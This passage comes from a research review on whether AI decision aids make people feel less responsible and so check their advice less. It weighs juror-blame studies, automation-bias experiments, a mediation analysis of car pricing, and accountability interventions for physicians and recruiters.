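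Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's agreement on their ratings. In 2020, agreement added 1.22 points to a doctor's rating, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among US adults three years later, it added only 0.42. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the drop could also reflect the studies' different recruitment panels and slightly different questions.

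The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so Tobia and colleagues interpret the rejected advice as correct and the accepted advice as wrong. The ratings therefore compare a doctor who made the same mistake as the AI with one who made a mistake the AI would have prevented. They don't cover doctors who override bad advice, because those patients come to no harm and have no reason to sue.

Neither study included a doctor working without AI, so neither can show whether following advice protects doctors from blame or overriding it exposes them to more. Michael Bernstein and colleagues included that comparison in an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when the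 radiologist had no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it.

*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance (*p* = .33). The pattern was similar in the lung case, where about 64% sided with the patient's family without AI, 65% when the AI had also missed the abnormality and 79% when it had found it. Radiologists who agreed with the AI were not reliably blamed less than those who had no AI, but those who disagreed with a correct AI were blamed more.

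Agreeing with the AI did seem to help when jurors learned how accurate it was. When they were told that only 1% of the scans the AI cleared contained an abnormality, the share siding with the patient in the brain case fell to 34%. Bernstein suggests that error rates remind jurors that AI can be wrong. That explains why they might forgive someone who contradicted an AI prone to false alarms, but it explains the 34% less well, since a 1% error rate makes the AI look very good. Jurors may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such an accurate system missed it.

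A radiologist can also reduce the blame for overriding AI by visibly checking more. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a follow-up with 282 participants, again described a radiologist who rejected a correct warning from AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors faulted the radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the result and again afterwards. Fear of blame could therefore make people check more, if others can see the checking.

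The penalty for overriding also gives people only a limited reason to follow bad advice. Suppose that, after a patient is harmed, jurors side against 50% of doctors who followed an AI and 73% of those who overrode it. Overriding still lowers a doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit if it makes harm at least a third less likely. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong should therefore usually override it, even out of self-interest. Fear of blame would most affect doctors who only slightly doubt the AI, because overriding it would make them more likely to lose a lawsuit.

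Real liability is less predictable than these figures suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. Actual jurors also hear experts for both sides and know far more about the case than study participants do.

### The moral crumple zone

Observers may blame the person working with a machine rather than the machine itself. Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone, which protects a technology and its makers by putting the blame on an operator who had little control over the system. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 paper on lessons from technological disasters, gives the example of a nurse who has to supervise a medical chatbot. When the chatbot recommends a dangerous medicine, people blame the nurse for not catching it.

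One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

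The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but managers had ignored recurring trouble with a filter, and the designers had built a control room that hid information the operators needed. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission identified systemic problems but still wrote that, without human failures, it would have been a minor incident. The operators had overridden an automatic system that was right, and mock jurors judged radiologists most harshly in the same situation.

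Elish's argument is compatible with the idea that machines dilute responsibility, because the two make different comparisons. Blame is diluted when a person receives less of it than they would have working alone, while a person is in a crumple zone when they receive more than their control over the outcome justifies. If automation cuts an operator's control by 80% but their blame by only 30%, the operator's blame is diluted but still out of proportion to their control.

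The drivers in Longin and colleagues' study could fit this description, since they kept most of the responsibility for a crash. The reviewers in Liu and Li's study fit it less well. Between the lowest and highest levels of AI involvement, observers' ratings of the reviewer's control fell by 1.75 points, and their ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell by a similar amount, 1.69 points. At the highest level, observers held the AI more responsible than the human.

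Some of the difference may come from how much people knew. Liu and Li told participants exactly what the reviewer could and couldn't do. Newspaper readers in 1979 had no such summary, and one Associated Press report that Elish quotes mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Elish also chose accidents in which operators had received much of the blame, so the cases show how a crumple zone can arise but not how often it does.

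### What users expect

Protection from blame can cause overreliance only if people expect leniency and act on it. Feier and colleagues found no clear sign that they do. Participants delegated to the machine 56% of the time and to another person 46% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The best predictor of delegation was how many puzzles participants thought they had got wrong. They seemed to delegate because they doubted their own answers, even though delegating to the machine would have brought them slightly more leniency.

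Some professionals may expect human advisers to shield them from blame better than algorithms would. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. If that is typical, fear of blame would lead such managers to consult a colleague and rely less on the machine.

An operator who expects to be blamed for a machine's error has a strong reason to check its advice carefully, however much of the blame they think they deserve. That expectation would work against diffusion of responsibility, but only for people who have the time and information to check. The nurse supervising the chatbot may know who will be blamed and still have no time to look up every drug. Other operators may not foresee the blame, and could feel that the machine is in charge until an investigator asks why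 they didn't stop it.

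## Studies that measure responsibility and reliance in the same people

If feeling less responsible makes people check less, among users of the same aid, those who feel least responsible should miss the most errors. The few studies that have measured both responsibility and reliance found a link in roughly this direction, including Stieglitz and colleagues' chatbot study. The cause of the link is much harder to establish, because trust in the aid, doubts about one's own ability and hindsight could also produce it.

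### Students who left the gauges to an aid

In the first study in Skitka's NASA report, 80 students worked alone on the same simulated flight task that crews did in the later study. Each student flew eight flights of about eight minutes, with 100 events in total. Half of the students had the same kind of aid as the crews, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The other half had only the gauges and the map. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

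Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the study in a journal as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's summary gives error rates of 41% with the aid, 3% without it and 65% for wrong instructions, which match the averages above. The one figure in the NASA report that doesn't match is in Skitka's discussion, which says that students with the aid were right on 65% of the unannounced events. They missed an average of 2.44 out of six, so they were right on 59%. The 65% is probably the error rate for wrong instructions, used here by mistake.

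After the flights, students rated on a seven-point scale how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the map. Among 39 students who had the aid, those who gave higher ratings made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These figures are rough because the group was so small, and the true correlation with omission errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.66.

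The diffusion proposal predicts this. But students also rated whether the aid had helped them respond more accurately, and this belief correlated with the errors almost as strongly, at 0.44 for omission and 0.59 for commission. With 39 people, the difference between 0.59 and 0.66 is too small to be informative. The study therefore supports an explanation based on trust about as well as one based on responsibility.

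In a third set of answers, students estimated how often the aid had failed. According to the table of correlations in the NASA report, students who estimated more failures made fewer errors, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.44. The report's text describes the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable were the least likely to make errors, and Skitka calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". If the table is right, there is no contradiction, because students who thought the aid improved their accuracy also made more errors. This agreement makes the table more believable than the text.

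Even so, the estimates don't show that doubting the aid protected anyone, because the errors could have produced the estimates. A student who spotted an event that the aid had missed learned that the aid could miss events, while a student who overlooked the same event had one fewer failure to count.

Exaggerated trust doesn't explain the results well either. On average, students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. If they believed it missed almost one event in five, they had good reason to watch the gauges, yet they missed 41% of the events it didn't announce. They may have trusted the aid more during the flights than when they filled in the questionnaire.

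Leaving the gauges to the aid was also a reasonable strategy. A student who only followed the aid would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events. Students without the aid averaged about 84, and those with it about 89. Some of the students who said they had off-loaded responsibility may simply have noticed that the aid was usually right. They could have done better by also watching the gauges, but that would have taken more effort.

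Students' reports of their own effort showed no sign of loafing. The two groups reported trying equally hard, and reported effort was not significantly related to either kind of error. However, the questions asked whether students had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster on each flight, not how often they had looked at a silent gauge.

### Trust and responsibility in pricing used cars

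In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to estimate how much trust and responsibility each contribute to overreliance. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. Of the 200, 102 also saw an explanation of how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer. The AI had been 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers tampered with its input so that half of its answers in the experiment were wrong. Participants never learned how well they or the AI were doing.

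The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one. On average this happened about once in twelve cars, and 53% of participants never did it. Such a switch is overreliance on any definition, although participants found the task hard and some of the correct answers they gave up must have been guesses.

After the last car, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning (perceived transparency), how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the relation between two variables into separate paths.

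One route goes from transparency to responsibility and from there to wrong switches. People who scored one standard deviation higher on transparency scored about 0.664 standard deviations higher on the AI's responsibility. Among people with the same trust and perceived transparency, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the AI's responsibility made about 0.327 standard deviations more wrong switches. Multiplying 0.664 by 0.327 gives 0.217, the effect that passes through responsibility. One standard deviation of wrong switches was 1.38 cars, so the effect is about 0.3 of an extra wrong switch over the twelve cars.

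| Route from perceived transparency to wrong switches | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | 0.217 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | 0.211 |
| Direct | – | −0.255 |
| Total | 0.217 + 0.211 − 0.255 | 0.173 |

The direct effect, which is the relation that remains among people with the same trust and the same view of the AI's responsibility, was negative. Among such people, those who understood the AI's reasoning better gave up fewer correct answers, perhaps because they could see when the reasoning was poor. The two indirect effects summed to 0.428, which outweighed the direct effect and left a total effect of 0.173.

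Effects that run in opposite directions like this can cancel out in the total. If the direct effect had been −0.428, the total would have been zero, and a researcher who looked only at the total would have concluded that transparency made no difference. The percentage of the total that passes through responsibility is not a useful measure either, since the effect through responsibility (0.217) is 125% of the total (0.173).

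The direct effect is also less certain than it looks in the table. Without adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more wrong switches (a correlation of 0.139). The association becomes negative only after the analysis adjusts for trust and responsibility. Transparency and trust correlated at 0.774, so the adjusted estimate depends heavily on the few people who understood the AI's reasoning well but thought it incompetent, or the reverse.

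More importantly for the diffusion proposal, only the first step in the chain, whether people saw explanations, was randomized. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that explanations made the AI seem more transparent (a coefficient of 0.192). But nobody was randomly assigned to trust the AI or to hold it responsible, so all the coefficients in the table come from comparing people who already differed in these ways, for whatever reason.

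Matschak and colleagues write that the transparency explanations provide increases trust and shifts responsibility to the AI. But seeing explanations correlated at only about 0.10 with trust and with responsibility, which could easily be chance among 200 people. Multiplying the links from explanations through responsibility to wrong switches gives 0.192 × 0.664 × 0.327, or 0.042. That is roughly one extra wrong switch for every nine people who saw explanations.

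### Reliance may come before the ratings

A mediation analysis can't establish which variable causes the other. The researchers choose the direction of each effect, and the analysis estimates its size. In the car study, ratings of the AI's responsibility correlated with wrong switches at 0.316, and the correlation would be the same if the switches had caused the ratings.

That may well have happened, and it may have happened in the chatbot study too. Participants rated the AI's responsibility after they had priced all twelve cars, so anyone who had often switched to its answers could agree that "this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation" simply because it was true. The statement about off-loading in the flight study has the same weakness, since a student who had stopped watching the gauges would recognise it as a description of their own behaviour.

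If participants' ratings only reflect what they did, the ratings should correlate with both good and bad switches, because participants couldn't tell them apart. There is some support for this, since ratings of the AI's responsibility also correlated with switches from a wrong answer to a right one, at 0.188. In the full model, responsibility significantly predicted only the bad switches, a contrast that Matschak and colleagues emphasize. But the difference between 0.188 and the 0.316 correlation for bad switches could be chance in a sample of this size. A correlation with both kinds of switch doesn't rule out diffusion either, because people who have stopped checking will accept both good and bad advice. Matschak and colleagues tested two alternative models, but neither allowed the switches to affect the ratings.

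Another problem is that people may misremember how accountable they felt. Among the airline pilots studied by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, those who felt more accountable double-checked more. But when these pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, such as confirmation of an engine fire.

### A habit of passing decisions to others

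One way around the problem of order is to measure something people already have before they start the task. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured "buckpassing", a habit of leaving decisions to others, in 810 volunteers aged 12 to 90. The volunteers scored between 0 and 12 on six statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

The volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, imagining that their answers would go into a pamphlet on children's health. They could answer each one straight away, or first reveal ChatGPT's verdict and then, if they wanted, its explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong, and the researchers had warned the volunteers that the AI might make mistakes.

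People with high buckpassing scores looked at the verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for people with low scores. They were also more likely to report relying on the AI most or all of the time (20%, compared with 12%). People who opened an explanation spent an average of 14 seconds on it before answering, and 0.4 seconds less for each additional point on the buckpassing scale. A fairly high score is about six points above a fairly low one, which would mean about 2.4 seconds less. The difference in how often people looked at the verdict became uncertain (*p* = .06) once Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI.

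In this study, it is fairly clear that participants' general way of making decisions came before their behavior in the task, because answering ten questions about food is unlikely to change it. However, participants answered seven of the 17 questions about their decision-making after the task.

The study's evidence on overreliance is less clear. Someone who already has an opinion can ask for the AI's verdict as one more source, without checking any less. The time spent with explanations is closer to a measure of checking, but the difference was small. When the verdict was wrong, participants were right 23% of the time if they had looked at it and 57% if they had not, though some of this gap must come from people looking when they were unsure. Among people who saw wrong verdicts, those with high buckpassing scores did not do significantly worse than those with low scores. Their overall accuracy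 was also similar, at 68% and 71%.

Buckpassing also differs from felt responsibility. People may want someone better informed to decide because they want to avoid responsibility, or because they respect expertise. Mei and colleagues suggest stress and low confidence as explanations, since earlier research had linked both to buckpassing. A volunteer who knows little about nutrition may feel entirely responsible for the children who will read the pamphlet and still have good reason to look at the AI's verdict.

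### Trust and ignorance as common causes

Reliance on an AI and the responsibility people assign to it can rise together even if neither affects the other, because a third factor can cause both. For example, someone who thinks an AI is good at pricing cars will follow it more often and will also credit it with more of the result.

The car study allows a rough test of this. Trust correlated with the AI's responsibility at 0.645 and with wrong switches at 0.263. If trust were the only reason that responsibility and wrong switches went together, their correlation would be about 0.17 (0.645 × 0.263), but it was 0.316. Trust, as Matschak and colleagues measured it, therefore accounts for about half of the link, and a correlation of about 0.20 remains among people who trust the AI equally. This is the best evidence in these studies that responsibility is related to overreliance for some reason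 besides trust.

The same comparison isn't possible for the flight study, because Skitka did not report how closely students' answers about responsibility correlated with their answers about accuracy. If that correlation were 0.5, the correlation between off-loading and omission errors would fall from 0.44 to about 0.28 among students who rated the aid equally accurate, which could be chance in a group of 39. If it were 0.8, the correlation with omission errors would fall to about 0.16. The correlation between off-loading and commission errors would remain stronger, at about 0.52 in the first case and 0.39 in the second.

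The association that remains in the car study after adjusting for trust could still have another common cause, most obviously ignorance of cars. People who have no idea what a used car costs will drop their own answers easily and will say, correctly, that their final answers came mostly from the AI. Matschak and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, knowledge of AI and experience with AI, but not for knowledge of cars. To produce the remaining correlation of 0.20 by itself, ignorance would need to correlate at about 0.45 with both responsibility ratings and wrong switches among people with equal trust (0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.20). A correlation that strong is not implausible, and several weaker causes together could have the same effect.

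Adjusting for trust can also remove too much. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to feel more dispensable beside a better aid. If trust leads people to hand over responsibility, and this leads them to check less, then part of the effect attributed to trust passes through responsibility. Matschak and colleagues tested a model in which trust and responsibility influence each other, and rejected it because it fitted the data less well. But the difference was only 1.3 points on the Bayesian information criterion, and statisticians usually consider a difference below 2 too small to choose between models.

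### The AI's responsibility and one's own

Matschak and colleagues define their measure as responsibility that a person gives to the AI "rather than to oneself", but all four statements that participants rated were about the AI. One was that the AI should get credit for most of what had been accomplished. None was about how responsible participants themselves felt, which is what matters for the diffusion proposal.

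People can assign responsibility to a machine without feeling less responsible themselves. A used-car dealer might say that the AI produced nearly all of the price estimates but still feel wholly responsible for them, because the dealership will lose money if they are wrong. An employee there might give the AI no credit and still feel little responsibility, because they see the prices as the owner's problem. On Matschak and colleagues' scale, responsibility would seem to have shifted to the machine for the dealer but not for the employee.

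In Kirchkamp and Strobel's money game, people held a computer partner less responsible than a human one but felt no more responsible themselves. If the same is true when people price cars, a high responsibility rating for the AI is weak evidence of how responsible the person felt. Skitka's statement is a closer measure of that, since people can only off-load responsibility they had to begin with, but it doesn't measure how much they kept.

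A small change to Matschak and colleagues' experiment would deal with several of these problems. After the sixth car, the researchers could ask participants how responsible they felt for getting the prices right and, separately, how responsible they held the AI. If people who felt less responsible then gave up more correct answers over the last six cars, those later switches could not have caused the ratings. Habits from the first six cars or ignorance of cars might still have shaped both the ratings and the later switches. Only an experiment that changes how responsible people feel could rule out such causes.

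## Experiments that change how responsible or accountable people are

Experimenters can't simply assign a feeling of responsibility, so most have changed accountability instead. They tell some participants that they will have to explain their decisions afterwards, and compare how much these participants and the others rely on an aid. Accountability can make people more careful whatever caused their errors, so if the accountable participants make fewer errors, that doesn't show that the others made errors because they had handed some of their responsibility to the aid.

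### What a remedy reveals about the cause

If a factory paid its inspectors a bonus for every defect they found, they would probably miss fewer defects, but that would not show that a robot working with them had caused their earlier mistakes by making them feel less responsible. Having to justify one's decisions is a similar general incentive, so a drop in errors when people are held accountable does not show that diffusion of responsibility caused those errors.

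The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that accountability makes people put in more effort without making them better at judging which information to use. Participants made predictions, sometimes from useful information alone and sometimes from useful information mixed with irrelevant details. Those who expected to justify their predictions responded more to extra useful information, but irrelevant details also influenced them more. Participants weren't sharing the task with a machine, so accountability can't have worked by restoring responsibility that people had shifted to one.

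The same general increase in effort would reduce overreliance on many aids. A more thorough inspector looks at more of the board, and so is more likely to find a defect that the robot missed.

Accountability and diffusion are closely linked in research on human groups. In 1981 Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané repeated the shouting experiments, but led students to believe that the experimenters could measure each person's noise even in a group, and the loafing disappeared. When students believed that nobody could ever identify their individual noise, they made as little effort alone as in groups. A person shouting alone has nobody to share responsibility with, so the low effort alone probably came from the lack of evaluation.

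Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, attributes this to hard work going unrewarded when no one notices it. Making people's work visible can also reduce loafing that has some other cause. For example, an inspector who skips checks because the robot makes them seem unnecessary may do them if a supervisor is going to read the results, even though the checks still seem unnecessary.

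*Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985) reports two experiments with human partners that came closer to changing responsibility itself. In the first, 23 men evaluated job descriptions. Those who believed they shared responsibility for the task produced fewer evaluations and used simpler strategies than those who believed they alone were responsible. In the second, 41 men and women did the same task, and those working as sole judges again used more of the available information.

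Diffusion of responsibility would produce this result. However, people who share a task also know that their own ratings count for less and that perhaps nobody will look at them separately. The instruction to share responsibility therefore changed how useful and visible each person's work seemed, as well as how responsible they might feel.

### Students and pilots who had to account for themselves

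The best-known experiment on accountability and automated aids is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which students did a simulated flight task with an aid. Students whom the experimenters made accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Making students accountable for their response speed, or for keeping a symbol on its target, did not bring the same benefit. According to *Check the box!* (2023), a later study of recruitment software, the students in the 2000 experiment who were accountable for their decisions also checked the aid's recommendations more.

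Making students accountable for speed did not help, though it should have helped at least a little if any kind of accountability restored their feeling of responsibility for the whole flight. Students seem instead to have worked on whatever they expected the experimenters to ask about. Comparing the aid's message with a gauge takes time, so a student who has to explain slow responses has a reason not to do it. Concern about being evaluated explains this better than a general feeling of responsibility does, although people can also feel responsible for only one part of a job.

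Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, and that commission errors came partly from overlooking information and partly from believing that the aid had better judgement. They did not attribute the errors mainly to diffusion of responsibility. All the students compared had an aid, so the comparison can't show whether accountability would have helped people without one just as much.

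In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

A general increase in effort would produce a similar result even if accountability had no specific effect on reliance on a bad aid, because a worse aid gives careful students more mistakes to correct. Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 targets, and students who are not accountable catch half of its mistakes. They will be left with 20 errors if the aid is 60% reliable and 10 if it is 80% reliable. If accountability makes students catch 90% of the mistakes, the numbers fall to four and two, a difference that would be hard to detect among 52 people.

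People may also change their behaviour without reporting that they feel more accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a simulation game with an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their own and the agent's scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the study's measure of accountability, or in how demanding they found the game.

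The question may have been poor, since people can feel fully answerable for a decision without feeling ready to defend it. Wilkins also compared the groups on 11 measures, which makes a chance result more likely. But if the interview did change people's behaviour, the rating did not reflect the change. This is a reason to be cautious about other experiments in which ratings of responsibility stayed about the same, including the circuit-board study by Cymek and colleagues.

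In a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, assigned accountability had no significant effect on performance. An encouraging result came only from a later analysis, which grouped pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

That analysis is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The experimenters assigned pilots to be accountable or not, but they did not control who felt accountable, so the result may reflect differences that existed before the flight. Pilots may also have judged how accountable they felt by how carefully they had flown. After a planned comparison fails, researchers can divide participants in many other ways, some of which will show a difference by chance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also reported results for people who perceived themselves as accountable, which raises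 similar doubts.

Airline pilots already answer to employers and regulators throughout their careers, so an experimenter's questions may add little accountability. The lack of an effect on them therefore doesn't prove that accountability is useless. Students normally answer to nobody for a simulated flight, so they have more room to change. If this explains why the students improved and the pilots didn't, extra accountability might do little for many of the professionals who use decision aids at work.

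### Warning recruiters about errors or about responsibility

*Check the box!* compared instructions about the aid's errors with instructions about the user's responsibility. The 93 participants, most of them psychology students, imagined working in human resources and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. They had up to ten minutes per job.

A dashboard rated each applicant's suitability, and participants could open pages with more information. For each job, the researchers had planted three mistakes in the ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only on the second level of pages, which described each applicant's education, abilities and personality. A third level contained the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

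Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. Another group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The main averages were:

| Measure | Basic description only | Warning about errors | Statement of responsibility |
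|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they checked because they felt responsible (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed second-level pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on third-level pages, second job | 15.2 | 32.2 | 17.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |

The statement of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but did not significantly increase any measure of checking. Taken at face value, this contradicts the last step of the diffusion proposal, that people who feel more responsible check more. Similarly, in Skitka's study of flight crews, telling people that they had to verify the aid's instructions didn't help.

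But the rating is hard to interpret because it combines checking, responsibility and the law in one question. Participants rated how much they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because the data protection law made them feel responsible. People in the other groups had read nothing about the law, so they had little reason to agree even if they felt fully responsible for the applicants. The higher rating may mainly show that people who had read about the law remembered their instructions.

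The experiment also couldn't rule out a useful increase in checking. For the first job, people who read about their responsibility opened about two more pages of detail than the group with only the basic description. The confidence interval ran from about four fewer pages to eight more, so it included the increase of about seven pages that the error warning produced. The researchers compared each instruction only with the basic description, and their results don't establish that one instruction worked better than another.

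The evidence for the error warning is modest. The researchers measured time, clicks and pages visited at three levels of detail for both jobs, and only four of these 18 measures differed significantly between the group that read the warning and the group with the basic description. Three of the four concerned the chatbot conversations, where participants could not have found the planted mistakes. For the first job, the average times spent on the pages beyond the opening screen add up to about 231 seconds for people who had read the warning and about 310 seconds for those who had not. The warning may therefore have changed where people looked more than how long they looked.

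None of this made the choices significantly better. Every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement.

Still, people who read the error warning checked more on some measures, even though their responsibility ratings were almost the same as those of the group given the basic description. A change in trust is enough to explain this. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites other research in which making verification more worthwhile reduced overreliance, and that result can also be explained without a change in responsibility.

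The researchers offer two reasons why the statement of responsibility had so little effect. One is that earlier research suggests people perform better when they have to account for how they make a decision, but not when they have to account for its outcome. But the participants expected questions about their reasoning, so the instruction did cover how they decided. Accountability for the process also doesn't reliably help. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) asked people to justify randomly selected judgements in two experiments, and found that this changed neither their accuracy nor how they reached their judgements.

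The more convincing explanation is that people in a laboratory generally expect the experimenters to evaluate them, so even a group that receives no special instruction is somewhat accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had found responsibility difficult to manipulate for this reason. If so, these experiments compare moderate accountability with slightly more of it, and probably underestimate what would happen at a workplace where nobody looks at the results.

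### Splitting responsibility between physicians and developers

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) changed who was responsible. They analysed the answers of 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups, who diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, the physicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and explanation, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

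Three groups read a statement about the division of responsibility between physicians and the AI's developers. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another read that physicians and developers were equally responsible. The third group had a "dynamic" arrangement, with reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received no statement or reminders.

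| Arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Reminders at disagreements | 71.7% | 4 points |

Only the reminders clearly changed accuracy. Physicians who received them were significantly more accurate than the control group (*p* = .004), the full-responsibility group (*p* = .003) and the equal-responsibility group (*p* < .001). Full responsibility made almost no difference compared with the control (*p* = .93).

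The result for equal responsibility is less certain. These physicians' accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower than the control group's, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .07). They also did worse than physicians with full responsibility, and that difference was just significant (*p* = .047). However, Liu and Wu compared accuracy between six pairs of groups, and a standard correction for that many comparisons would require a *p*-value below about .008. The evidence was much clearer for the match between confidence and accuracy, which fell by 38 points, compared with 15 in the control group (*p* < .001).

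If these differences are real, they suggest that officially dividing responsibility can do harm that merely having an aid does not. The control group had the same AI as the other groups, so if the AI alone had made physicians feel much less responsible, reminding them that they were fully responsible should have improved their diagnoses. Perhaps physicians assume they are fully responsible unless told otherwise, and so learned nothing new from the reminder. The experiment was too small to be sure, since the confidence interval is compatible with the reminder raising or lowering accuracy by about nine points.

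Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they describe diffusion as a plausible explanation that their experiment didn't establish. The lower accuracy could have other explanations. Physicians told that developers bear half the responsibility may infer that the AI is about as competent as a doctor, and so trust it more. They may also expect developers to share the legal liability, which would reduce their own legal risk from a mistake. Either belief could lower their accuracy even if they felt as responsible for the patient as before.

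Some of the other results are hard to explain by diffusion of responsibility. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI more, changed their diagnoses more often, and took less credit for themselves than physicians in the other two groups. Yet the reminder group ended with the highest accuracy and the equal-responsibility group with the lowest. If taking less credit is a sign of feeling less responsible, the physicians who received reminders did best while feeling less responsible than the control group. But credit is only a rough measure of how responsible they felt, and they rated it after finishing all ten cases.

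All four groups had similar accuracy before they saw the AI's advice, so the large difference between the equal-responsibility and reminder groups must come from which advice they accepted. Physicians who received reminders seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad. Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right, so it is unclear how much of the equal-responsibility group's switching was overreliance.

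The reminders may have worked by directing attention. A message that appears when two diagnoses conflict shows physicians which case to reread while they can still change their answer. *Is That Clear?* notes that interventions that encourage people to deliberate can reduce overreliance, even though users like them less. To test whether the mention of responsibility mattered, researchers could give another group a neutral message at the same moments, such as "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's. Please read the case again." If that group did equally well, responsibility would not be needed to explain the improvement.

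Liu and Wu suggest that physicians might also develop alert fatigue and stop paying attention to reminders they see too often, but ten cases in one session are too few to test for this.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

These experiments lack a comparison that would help separate diffusion of responsibility from the general benefits of accountability. Researchers need to vary both whether people have an aid and whether they are accountable, which requires four groups. For example, participants could inspect circuit boards that include 20 difficult defects. Half would work alone, and half would inspect the boards after a robot had checked them and left those 20 defects unmarked. Within each half, some would expect a supervisor to review their results with them, and the rest would know that nobody could trace the results to them. Everyone would rate how responsible they felt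 before learning how many defects they had missed.

The following invented numbers show how many of the 20 defects people might miss on average if each explanation were true. "High" and "low" refer to accountability.

| Explanation | Alone, low | Alone, high | With aid, low | With aid, high | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | 6 | 5 | 10 | 6 | The aid lowers it and accountability restores it |
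| Weak accountability | 6 | 5 | 10 | 6 | The aid does not lower it |
| Trust or poor attention | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 | The aid does not lower it |
| Rational saving of effort | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | The aid does not lower it |

If responsibility diffuses to the aid, accountability should help people who use the aid more than people who work alone, because those working alone have lost no responsibility. In the example, accountability prevents four misses with the aid (10 − 6) and one without it (6 − 5). The difference between these effects, three misses, is called an interaction.

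Accountability may make everyone try harder even if people make extra errors because they trust the robot or look only where it has put marks. In that case, accountability prevents two misses among people working with the robot and two among people working alone, so the interaction is zero. People with the robot still miss four more defects than people working alone, because accountability has not removed the cause of the extra errors.

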